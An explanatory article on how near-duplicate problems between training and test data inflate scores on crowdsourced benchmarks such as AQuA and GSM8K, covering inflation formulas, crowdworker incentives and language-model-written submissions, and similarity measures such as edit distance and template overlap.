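# Near-duplicates between training and test data in crowdsourced benchmarks

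## Held-out tests and near-duplicates

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to score and compare artificial intelligence models. Its makers often split the problems into training data, which a model learns from, and held-out test data, which they use to check how well the model does on problems it has not seen. A near-duplicate is a problem that matches another except for small changes in numbers, names or wording. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a model can get the test problem right by recalling the training problem.

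Crowdsourcing makes near-duplicate pairs common. A benchmark's makers post a small writing job online, and many people who never meet each write a few problems for a fee. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) introduced AQuA, a collection of about 100,000 algebra problems, and reports that workers were asked to pick one of five existing problems and write a similar one.

### What a test score estimates

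Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments and list four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public ranking of models. In MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, the learning problem is to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy:

accuracy = test problems answered correctly ÷ all test problems

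A test score matters mainly as an estimate of expected accuracy, the chance that the model will correctly answer a new problem from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for interpreting it this way. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on it. The test problems must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

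A small test set does limited harm. AQuA has 250 test problems, and a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score within about three points of that, above or below. More test problems would narrow the error. Dependence between training and test data pushes the score upward every time, and more test problems of the same kind do not help. According to MLweb's textbook page *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, the test error no longer counts as an estimate of performance on new data once independence is broken.

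A random split, which assigns each problem independently to the training or test set, keeps the two sets independent if people wrote the problems separately, but not if the collection contains near-duplicates. Suppose the makers hold out 10% of a collection at random. If a test problem has one near-duplicate in the collection, that near-duplicate has a 90% chance of being in the training data. If it has two, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is 99%.

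The high score is a fair forecast of how the model would do on a new batch of problems from the same workers, because that batch would also be full of altered copies. But people usually read a score on algebra problems as a sign that the model can do algebra, and the copies are poor evidence for that. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) discuss a related argument that a language model may be useful simply because its training covers every common task. They accept this, but want anyone who relies on the argument to say that the usual statistical assumptions no longer hold.

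Benchmark designers used to choose both the training and the test data, so they could compare the two. Language model developers now choose their own training data and often do not release it, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. This also affects rankings. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the situation to an exam for which a weaker student has come better prepared.

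### Kinds of duplicate

A test set might include this problem: "One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3 hours. How long do both pipes take together?" The first pipe fills 1/6 of the tank in an hour and the second fills 1/3. Together they fill half, so the answer is 2 hours. The training data might contain any of the following.

| Kind of training item | Example | Answer | What a model can reuse |
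|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same text | 2 hours | The answer |
| Paraphrase | Two pipes feed one tank. Alone, the first needs 6 hours to fill it and the second needs 3. How long does it take with both open? | 2 hours | The answer, if the model matches the two wordings |
| Replica | One pipe fills a tank in 12 hours and another fills it in 4 hours. How long do both pipes take together? | 3 hours | The method, with other numbers put in |
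| Shared template | Ana can paint a fence in 10 hours and Ben can paint it in 15. How long do they need together? | 6 hours | The method, if the model sees the same structure in another story |
| Semantic duplicate | Write a program that reads how long each of several machines needs for a job and prints how long they need together. | A program | The method, in a more general form |
| Same topic only | A tank holds 900 litres and a pipe delivers 15 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? | 60 minutes | The setting and vocabulary |

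An exact duplicate repeats the test item word for word, apart from formatting, while a paraphrase asks the same thing in other words and has the same answer. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked samples from three sets of factual questions by hand and found that 28% to 34% of test questions had a paraphrase in the training data. In 81 of 100 pairs they looked at more closely, the questions differed by only a word or two.

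The term "replica" comes from the AQuA paper. To write a replica, a crowdworker starts from an existing problem, called the seed problem, makes minimal edits, usually to the numbers, and changes the answer to match. A model that had stored "3 hours" from the replica in the table would therefore get the test problem wrong. It has to store the steps and apply them to the new numbers, which is harder than copying an answer but much easier than working out the steps for itself.

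A template is what remains of a problem or its equation after placeholders replace the specific numbers. The pipe and fence problems share the template (n₁ × n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂). *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (2016) distinguishes template overlap from lexical overlap, the reuse of the same words, because each can help a solver differently. It also notes that several solvers of that period worked on the assumption that the training data contained similar equation templates. A test that shared no templates with the training data would have removed what those solvers relied on. Problems that are near-duplicates or share a template form a family.

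Semantic duplicates are the loosest kind. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as one if it has the same logical core as the test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They also count a training item that poses a broader task including the test item, as the program in the table does. The fence problem also meets this definition, so the kinds overlap. Semantic duplicates matter most in the very large text collections used to train language models.

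Training on texts that share only a topic with test items seems to improve scores little. Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on texts that resembled benchmark items but did not duplicate them. Its accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, was 66.0% before this training. Afterwards it was 68.6% with texts from one collection and 65.3% with texts from another, which is no clear change.

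However, similarly worded problems can require different methods. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, give an example in which Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The solution is 8 − 3 if the question is how many pens Jack has now, and 5 + 3 if it is how many Mary has. The two texts differ by only one name, so their edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) is small, but a model that reused the equation from the first would get the second wrong.

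### How recall can pass for reasoning

Lewis and colleagues built a program that finds the training question most similar to the test question and returns that question's answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, it got 26.7% right. BART, a neural network that they had trained on the same questions, got 26.5%. BART's overall score doesn't show how much its accuracy varied with overlap between the training and test data. Where the training data held a paraphrase of the test question, the look-up program got 69.4% right and BART 67.6%. Where neither the question nor its answer had appeared in training, the look-up program scored zero and BART 0.8%.

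Copying the label of the nearest training example can work even without near-duplicates. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, tested this method on a range of language datasets. On AG News, where the task is to sort news stories into four topics, it was right 89.8% of the time, against 95.5% for a trained model. But two unrelated business stories have the same label, so the copied label can be correct without any copied text. Word problems, by contrast, have many possible answers, so a copied number is rarely correct unless the two problems are nearly the same.

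Patel and colleagues removed the questions from the test problems in MAWPS and ASDiv-A, two collections of elementary arithmetic word problems, and left only the stories. The best model of the time still found the expected answer for 77.7% of problems in MAWPS and 64.4% in ASDiv-A. With the questions included, the best scores were 88.7% and 82.2%. The models had evidently learned which equation usually goes with which kind of story. This is evidence of pattern matching in general, and near-duplicates may explain only part of it.

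One natural check for memorised test items is to reword them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) rests on the assumption that a model that has memorised a published item should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase, while a model that has the skill should do equally well on both. This check works for memorised wording, but it could easily miss a model that learned the pipe method from a replica, since that model may answer both versions correctly.

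Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses a distinction from earlier work between memorisation, where the model has stored a test item, and exploitation, where the stored item changes its answer. A model can memorise an item without exploiting it, so counting duplicates cannot show how much they added to a score.

### The inflation formula

Inflation is the difference between a model's reported score and the score the same model would have got if its training data had contained no duplicates of test items. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same comparison to each correct answer, asking whether the model memorised it and what the model would have answered if it had not.

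Let *d* be the share of test items that have a near-duplicate in the training data. Let *A* be the accuracy on those items with the duplicates in training, *B* the accuracy on the same items without them, and *C* the accuracy on all other test items. Then:

reported score = *d* × *A* + (1 − *d*) × *C*

score without duplicates = *d* × *B* + (1 − *d*) × *C*

inflation = *d* × (*A* − *B*)

Suppose that 30% of test items have a near-duplicate in the training data, and that a model gets 90% of those items right. Without the duplicates, it would get 50% of them right, the same as its accuracy on the other items. The reported score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62%. Without the duplicates it would be 50%, so they inflate the score by 0.3 × 40 = 12 points.

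The formula assumes that *C* stays the same when the duplicates are removed. But removing data can make a model a little worse at everything, so a fall in the total score proves little by itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, a study of models that grade image captions. They trained the same model with and without the duplicates, then compared the change on duplicated test samples with the change on samples whose images the model had never seen.

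Including the duplicates in training raised the score of a model named Pearl by 6.4 points on the duplicated samples and 1.2 points on the unseen images. The difference of 5.2 points is the gain specific to duplication. For another model, DENEB, that gain was only 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although its training data contained half of the test samples. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with human ratings, not percentages of correct answers, so the formula does not apply exactly. Their results still show that inflation can be very small even when *d* is large. The gain depends on the model and on how often its training data repeats each item.

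### Why comparing test items is only a proxy

Training a large model twice is expensive, so many researchers instead compare one finished model's scores on test items with and without duplicates. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of this kind, the estimated performance gain, which is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items without detected duplicates. In the terms above, it equals *d* × (*A* − *C*), where *C*, the accuracy on other items, replaces *B*, which nobody has measured.

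In the example this makes no difference, because *B* and *C* are both 50%. But suppose the duplicated items are easier, and the model would have got 70% of them right anyway. It still scores 62% on the whole benchmark and 50% on the clean items, so the estimate is still 12 points, but the true inflation is 0.3 × (90 − 70) = 6 points. If the duplicated items are harder and the model would have got only 30% of them right, the true inflation is 18 points and the estimate is still 12.

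There is some evidence that duplicated items tend to be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the easier problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the language model GPT-3, warns that the clean items might instead be the easier ones, which would hide real inflation. The paper calls this unlikely because most of the measured differences were close to zero, and because small models, which were unlikely to be memorising, showed the same pattern.

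Wei and colleagues could test the proxy directly because they had pairs of models that differed only in whether the training data included certain test items. They simulated 500-item tests in which 30% of the items were contaminated, meaning present in the training data. Dropping the contaminated items recovered the clean score when contamination was random, but left the test too easy when mainly hard items were contaminated. To correct for this, they kept those items and estimated how the model would have done on them without contamination, using a second model to gauge each item's difficulty.

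## How crowdworkers produce near-duplicates

### The AQuA writing task

AQuA began with 34,202 seed problems, which were multiple-choice questions of the kind found on practice websites for the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study. Each came with a rationale, a short written explanation of the solution. Such sources include repeated problems even before crowdworkers start. In *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?*, a survey of research on word problems, Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues (2022) write that datasets taken from websites are bound to contain repetition.

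The makers then posted a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw five seeds, chose one and wrote a similar question with answer options and a rationale. The answer and rationale had to differ from the seed's. The makers checked some of each worker's submissions by hand. They collected 70,318 new questions, about two for every seed.

According to *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, the rule about answers was meant to prevent paraphrases of the seed. It should do that, because a paraphrase keeps the seed's answer, but changing a single number usually changes the answer too. One AQuA problem asks for the ratio of the speeds of two trains running in opposite directions, which pass a man on a platform in 27 and 17 seconds and pass each other in 23 seconds. If the speeds are x and y, the trains are 27x and 17y long, so 27x + 17y = 23(x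 + y), which gives 4x = 6y and a ratio of 3/2. If a worker changes 23 to 21, the equation gives 6x = 4y and a ratio of 2/3. The new question differs from the seed by one character, but it satisfies the rule because the answer is new and the rationale contains different numbers.

A second worker might change 23 to 22, which makes the ratio 1. That replica also satisfies the rule, which compares a submission only with its own seed. The two replicas are near-duplicates of each other as well as of the seed.

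The task's rules allowed this. The paper calls a small change in values valid as long as the worker rewrites the options and rationale to match. Other workers wrote new problems on the same topic that differed much more from the seed, and some copied problems from the web. The paper's description of the task doesn't give the share of each. The researchers expected the training set to contain replicas of held-out problems and removed those they found before release.

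### Why small edits pay

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed fee for each accepted item. Suppose the fee is 50 cents, and a near-duplicate takes 3 minutes to write while an original problem takes 12. A worker earns $10 an hour writing near-duplicates and $2.50 an hour writing original problems. If the requester accepts both, workers earn the most by changing an existing problem as little as the requester will allow.

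Letting workers choose among five seeds probably adds to this. If the makers showed all seeds equally often, each appeared about ten times while they collected 70,318 questions (5 × 70,318 ÷ 34,202 ≈ 10.3). Workers might pick a short problem with easily changed numbers almost every time, and never pick a long one with an awkward solution. So although the average was two new questions per seed, some seeds could have produced ten or so.

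One possible remedy is to pay workers extra for novelty. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki, 2017) tested this in one of 13 versions of a paraphrasing task on Mechanical Turk. Each version collected 10 paraphrases of each of 20 prompt sentences and paid 5 cents per paraphrase. The standard version paid a 5-cent bonus for a paraphrase that matched another worker's, while the novelty version paid the bonus for one that matched no other worker's.

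The novelty bonus made almost no difference. In both versions, 99% of the correct paraphrases were distinct. The paraphrases scored 68 on PINC in the standard version and 69 with the novelty bonus. PINC runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a paraphrase shares fewer short word sequences with its prompt. Changing one word could be enough to earn the bonus, so a bonus that grew with the distance from earlier submissions might work better.

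### Copies from the web

AQuA's instructions prohibited workers from copying problems from the web, because two workers who used the same site could submit the same problem. AQuA checked for copying by looking up a submission's nearest neighbours in the collection, since a problem that several workers had submitted probably came from a website.

The method depends on copies colliding. Suppose that workers copy *n* problems in total and pick each one at random from *N* problems on the web. The chance that a given copy matches none of the others is:

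(1 − 1/*N*)^(*n* − 1)

With 1,000 problems on the web, this gives the following results.

| Copies submitted | Share that match another copy | Copies with no match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 91 |
| 500 | 39% | 303 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 271 |

The check therefore misses most copies when copying is rare, and still misses a few hundred when copying is common. Real workers do not pick problems at random. A search engine may lead many of them to the same few pages, so copies of popular problems would match each other more often than in the table, and copies of obscure problems less often.

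A worker who copies repeatedly is easier to catch than any single copied problem. If one worker submitted 10 of the 100 copies, each of a different problem, there is about a 60% chance that at least one matches another worker's copy. The benchmark's makers could then check everything the first worker submitted. A worker who copied only one problem would probably go undetected. A match does not prove copying, because two honest replicas of the same seed also match.

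A copied problem with no near-duplicate in the collection does not create overlap between AQuA's own training and test data. It can still contaminate a later evaluation if it is in the test set and the language model being tested has trained on the web page it came from.

### How the prompt shapes the submission

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the text that workers saw mattered more than the bonus. The standard instructions included two sample paraphrases that changed both the words and the sentence structure. When the samples changed only words, PINC fell from 68 to 55, but the share of correct paraphrases rose from 74% to 90%. In another version, later workers were prompted with an earlier worker's paraphrase chosen for how much it differed from the original sentence. PINC rose to 74, but only 68% of the paraphrases were correct.

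Long prompts also led to more reuse. PINC was only 38 for sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which were much longer than the others, and workers often kept large parts of them unchanged. An AQuA question averages 77 words and symbols, so a worker has a lot of text they could reuse.

Asking people to depart from the prompt does not fully solve this. Herzig and Berant (2019), in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing*, studied programs that turn a question into a formal database query. In one example, the prompt described a river "that traverses california and that has the largest length". The crowdworkers' paraphrase was "What river that traverses California has the largest length?", while the real question was "What is the longest river in California?" To measure the effect of such wording, Herzig and Berant took real questions about US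 geography and academic papers, generated a stilted version of each, and asked 12 graduate students in language processing to rewrite these versions and make the result significantly different.

They then trained one program on the real questions and another on the students' paraphrases, and tested both on other real questions. On geography, the program trained on real questions was 86.3% accurate and the one trained on paraphrases was 77.7% accurate. On academic papers, the figures were 83.4% and 73.5%. They could see the drop in accuracy because their test questions came from real use. A test set of paraphrases written from the same kind of prompt would probably have hidden most of it.

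Even a few sample questions in the instructions can influence the wording of a whole benchmark. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 crowdsourced language benchmarks and identified the most common word pattern in each set of instructions, such as "What is the name". On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the sample questions, 59% of the training items that workers wrote, and 62% of the test items. For two of the benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer in questions collected without samples than in those collected with them.

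Models also did somewhat better on test items that followed the pattern. On a scale of 0 to 100, the smaller models averaged 56.4 on those items and 52.4 on the rest, and the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. Differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. A shared opening phrase is also a much weaker resemblance than that between a replica and its seed. AQuA's large pool of seeds would have helped prevent one pattern from dominating the collection, but each seed could still lead to its own group of similar questions.

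*Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to get workers to write something different from earlier submissions. Taboo words are ones workers must avoid because earlier paraphrases relied on them heavily. Hints are unusual earlier paraphrases shown to workers as examples. Chaining uses unusual earlier paraphrases as the next prompts, much as one of the experiments above did.

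In a crowdsourced collection of banking questions, giving workers taboo words, which they may not use, reduced exact duplicates from 442 of 6,091 paraphrases (7%) to 58 of 5,999 (1%) and raised the number of different words from 946 to 1,487 (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023, *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*). For word problems, the same technique would mostly vary the stories, because a worker who may not write "pipe" or "tank" can still reuse the template with two people painting a fence.

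### GSM8K's collection rules

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), where they criticise AQuA for its "high degree of problem templatization". They wanted each GSM8K problem to be relatively unique, so that the score on held-out problems would mean more.

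Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems in GSM8K, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, to collect the rest. To help the writers, they supplied seed questions generated by the language model GPT-3. Writers could use these as they were, modify them, or write their own. The instructions said not to reuse settings or templates between questions. The researchers also computed similarity scores for pairs of problems and used them to give the writers feedback.

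GSM8K differs from AQuA mainly in its instructions to writers. AQuA's workers had to write a problem similar to an existing one, so a replica was a correct response, whereas GSM8K's writers were not allowed to reuse a template. Feedback during collection also lets a writer replace a weak problem and change habits before writing hundreds more, while a filter applied afterwards can only delete problems. Comparing the problems requires software, because 8,500 problems make about 36 million pairs.

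Projects can also check for duplicates when a worker submits a sentence. *Quda* (2020), a collection of questions people might ask about data, sought at least 20 paraphrases of each expert-written sentence and compared each new paraphrase with every sentence already in its database. It also rejected any paraphrase that took less than 5 seconds or fewer than 10 keystrokes, which would stop some of the quickest edits.

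These measures can remove close copies from a collection, but shared templates are harder to prevent. A similarity score based on wording would be low for the pipe and fence problems, although the same formula solves both. Cobbe and colleagues don't name their similarity measure when describing the process, so it is hard to judge what it could detect. Some sharing is also unavoidable, because GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic, and a two-step problem can combine addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in only 16 sequences.

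Comparing problems within a collection also doesn't detect copies elsewhere. A writer could submit a problem from a website, and a seed from GPT-3 could resemble text in GPT-3's training data. In later tests of GSM8K scores, researchers looked for this kind of overlap between the benchmark and language models' training data.

### Submissions written with language models

OpenAI openly gave its writers machine-generated seeds. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, crowdworkers have been able to generate whole submissions, and because they are paid per item, they have the same reason to do this as to make small edits. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 in June 2023 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. They ran the 46 summaries through a detector they had trained for this task, and estimated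 that workers had produced 33% to 46% of them with a language model. The sample was small, but the detector had been right 97% of the time on abstracts that were not in its training data.

A month later, some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Estimated use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when workers were told not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy its text.

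More recent figures vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for copying questions and pasting in long answers, or for admitting to using a language model. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of Prolific users in Germany, 6% said they used AI to write responses or choose answers, and 73% said they did not use it at all. Self-reports probably understate use, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of language-model use in the 2023 Prolific experiment admitted to it.

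Several studies have found that machine-assisted submissions resemble one another more than human ones do. In the 2023 experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues compared summaries of the same abstract and measured how much of their wording matched in the same order. The overlap was 45.6% for summaries labelled as machine-written and 27.1% for the others. However, the detector based those labels on the text itself, and may have flagged summaries partly because they shared typical ChatGPT phrasing, which would exaggerate the difference.

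Xu and Malkin mostly avoid that problem, because they flagged people by their behaviour. They measured how similar in meaning participants' answers to an open question about drone data were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.535 among flagged participants' answers and 0.347 among the others'. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153.

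But 41 of those 46 people came from Mechanical Turk, where about 40% of participants had closely related internet addresses. Some of them may have been the same person using several accounts, so language models may not explain all of the similarity.

*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes pairs of participants who gave identical, supposedly personal stories. One story was about a high-school cybersecurity workshop and a relative who fell for an online scam. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed machine-written submissions, and 32% of the 44 named high similarity across workers as one of the signs.

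Cegin and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT paraphrased banking questions with more variety than crowdworkers did. Given the same questions, it used 1,218 different words, against 946 for the crowd, and varied its sentence structures more. But 610 of its 5,850 paraphrases (10%) were exact duplicates, against 7% for the crowd, and a random split can put exact duplicates in both the training and test data. The researchers had set the model to avoid repeating words, which a crowdworker using the ordinary chat window would not normally do.

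The diversity techniques seem to help less with machines than with people. Cegin and colleagues tested them in 2024 on five language models and six datasets. Taboo words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations, but the gains were small and not statistically significant.

Restrictions on workers also have drawbacks. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% still appeared to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Many researchers instead remove suspect text afterwards. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 57% of the 44 researchers who had noticed such text had excluded those submissions, but 14% had kept some without special treatment.

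All these studies used summaries, survey answers or paraphrases, so their figures may not carry over to maths problems. On balance they suggest that language models make submissions more alike, especially when many workers give the same prompt to the same model. A task like AQuA's would be easy to hand to a model, since a worker could paste in a seed and ask for a similar question with a new story. The result could share the seed's template but few of its words, which would make it much harder to find than a replica with one number changed.

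## Measuring how alike two problems are

Searching a collection for near-duplicates requires a way to score how alike two problems are. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* used character-level edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, to list the AQuA training problems closest to each held-out one. This measure finds replicas well, but it misses most paraphrases and can give a very low distance to problems with different solutions. Several later measures fix one of these faults, though most have faults of their own.

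### Computing edit distance

A program works out the edit distance between two texts by first solving smaller versions of the same task. Call the texts *a* and *b*, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of *a* and the first j characters of *b*. If one of these pieces is empty, the program has to insert or delete every character of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

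- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes character i of *a*
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts character j of *b*
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if one has to replace the other

These are the only options because any sequence of edits has to end by deleting a character, inserting one, or pairing the last two. The program fills in a table row by row, and the bottom right cell holds the distance between the full texts. This is the table for turning "seven" into "eleven":

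| | (empty) | e | l | e | v | e | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| e | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| v | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| n | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

For the last cell, both letters are "n", so c is 0 and the program can copy the 2 from the cell diagonally above. The other two options would give 4. The distance is therefore 2, with one edit to insert an "e" at the start and one to replace the "s" with an "l".

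Some versions of edit distance use different weights. Jurafsky's lecture slides *Minimum Edit Distance* count a substitution as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion. The distance between "intention" and "execution" is then 8, but it is 5 if a substitution counts as 1. Published distances are comparable only if they use the same weights.

In the AQuA problem about two trains, a worker might change "27 seconds and 17 seconds" to "20 seconds and 15 seconds", which is an edit distance of 2 because one digit changes in each number. The worker would also have to change the 23 seconds in which the trains pass each other, since that time must lie between the other two. Changing it to 17 seconds adds 2 edits, and the equation 20x + 15y = 17(x + y) then gives a ratio of 2/3 instead of 3/2. The replica is only 4 edits away from the 191-character original, so it would be near the top of any list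 of closest problems.

### Cost, units and length

The table for texts of m and n characters has about m × n cells, so doubling both lengths quadruples the work. Comparing two questions as long as the one about trains means filling about 36,000 cells. If all of AQuA's questions were that long, comparing its 500 held-out problems with the other 104,000 would mean filling about 1.9 trillion cells. A computer that fills a billion cells a second would finish in about half an hour, but it would take more than two days to compare every problem in the collection with every other.

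A program can avoid much of this work because the edit distance between two texts is never less than the difference between their lengths. A search for problems within 10 edits of each other can therefore skip any pair whose lengths differ by more than 10.

Counting edits in words is also much faster. The train question has 34 words, so comparing two questions of that length requires computing about 1,200 cells. The choice of unit also changes the results. Replacing "more" with "fewer" takes 4 character edits and replacing "27" with "20" takes 1, but each counts as one word edit. Counting in words makes a new number a single edit however many digits it has, but it also makes "pipe" as different from "pipes" as it is from "tank".

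Raw distances are hard to compare between long and short problems. Two unrelated problems of 40 characters are at most 40 edits apart, while a 400-character problem and a replica with an extra sentence could be 60 apart. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the longer text:

normalised distance = edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

The result runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. The unrelated short problems could score as high as 1, while the long problem and its replica would score about 0.13.

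### Two ways edit distance fails

Replacing "more" with "fewer" in "Ann has 5 more pens than Tom" is an edit of one word, or four characters, but it turns an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The replica of the train problem was also four characters away from its original. No cut-off can separate these two cases, because the distance depends on how much text changed, regardless of how the change affects the solution.

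The pipe problem from earlier shows this failure and the opposite one. The original reads: "One pipe fills a tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3 hours. How long do both pipes take together?" The answer is 2 hours. Consider three variants:

- **Replica:** the times become 12 and 4 hours, and the answer is 3 hours.
- **Paraphrase:** the version in the earlier table of duplicates that begins "Two pipes feed one tank". The answer is still 2 hours.
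- **Look-alike:** the first pipe "empties" the tank instead of filling it. The tank gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of its volume each hour, so it takes 6 hours to fill.

The look-alike is 1 word edit from the original, the replica is 2 and the paraphrase is 22. In character edits, the replica is 3 away, the look-alike is 6 and the paraphrase is at least 25, because it is 25 characters longer. The paraphrase is by far the most distant on both measures, even though it is the only variant with the same answer as the original.

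When cleaning training data, missing a paraphrase is more serious than deleting a look-alike by mistake. A missed paraphrase can let a model recall a test answer, while a mistaken deletion loses one useful problem out of thousands.

### Common subsequences

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting some of its characters and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of "seven" and "eleven" is "even". If a substitution counts as two edits, the edit distance between two texts equals the sum of their lengths minus twice the length of their LCS.

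Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, used the LCS to check a large set of training questions for copies of benchmark questions. They scored each pair from 0 to 100:

similarity = 100 × length of the LCS ÷ length of the longer text

With this measure, one threshold can serve for both short and long questions. A score of 75 counted as contamination. The replica of the pipe problem scores 97 and the look-alike 95, so the measure cannot distinguish them either.

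Dividing by the longer text also gives a low score when a short question is copied into a much longer text. If a 100-character test question appears word for word inside a 300-character training text, the score is at most 33. Guha and colleagues therefore added a second check, which flags any training question that shares a run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test question.

They tested the two checks together on 3,092 contaminated questions and 3,000 clean ones. Some contaminated questions were exact copies. Others had been placed in a longer text, had several words and expressions replaced with equivalents, or had their formatting and sentence order changed. The checks missed only 12 of the contaminated questions and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. But the altered questions kept much of their original wording, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the checks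 catch full paraphrases like the one above.

### Overlap of words and word pairs

Edit distance and the LCS both depend on word order. Patel and colleagues give the example of "John has 8 marbles and 3 stones" and "John has 3 stones and 8 marbles". The two sentences use the same seven words and mean the same thing, but turning one into the other requires changing four words.

Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *MAWPS*, use a measure that is less sensitive to order. They list all the different single words and two-word sequences in each problem, then compare the lists:

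lexical overlap of a pair = entries in both lists ÷ entries in at least one list

The marble sentences have 13 entries each and share 10, so their overlap is 10/16, or 0.63. For the pipe problem, with punctuation and capitals ignored, the replica's overlap with the original is 34/46 = 0.74, the look-alike's is 38/43 = 0.88 and the paraphrase's is 14/76 = 0.18. The replica scores lower than the look-alike because each new number changes one word and two word pairs.

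The lexical overlap of a collection is the average over all its pairs of problems. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues found averages between 5.7% and 9.4% in six sets of word problems. This average can be low even when a collection contains many duplicates. Suppose that each problem in a collection of 1,000 has one exact copy in the collection, and that all other pairs have an overlap of 7%. Only 500 of the 499,500 pairs are identical, so they raise the average from 7% to about 7.1%.

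### Template overlap

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues also measure whether two problems share a template. For example, (12 × 2) + 7 = x and (6 × 15) + 105 = x both have the template (a × b) + c = x.

template overlap of a pair = 1 if the templates are the same, 0 if not

Comparing templates avoids both failures of edit distance. The replica and the paraphrase of the pipe problem have the same template as the original, (n₁ × n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂), so both score 1. The look-alike has a minus sign in place of the plus sign, so it scores 0.

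However, someone has to write a correct equation for every problem in a consistent form. An annotator could also write the pipe equation as 1 ÷ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which gives the same answer but would count as a different template unless a program simplified both to the same form.

A shared template is weak evidence of copying when the equation is as simple as a + b = x, and much stronger evidence when the equation is long. In AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, 37.2% of all pairs had the same template, compared with 3.3% in SimulEq-L, which includes problems with several equations.

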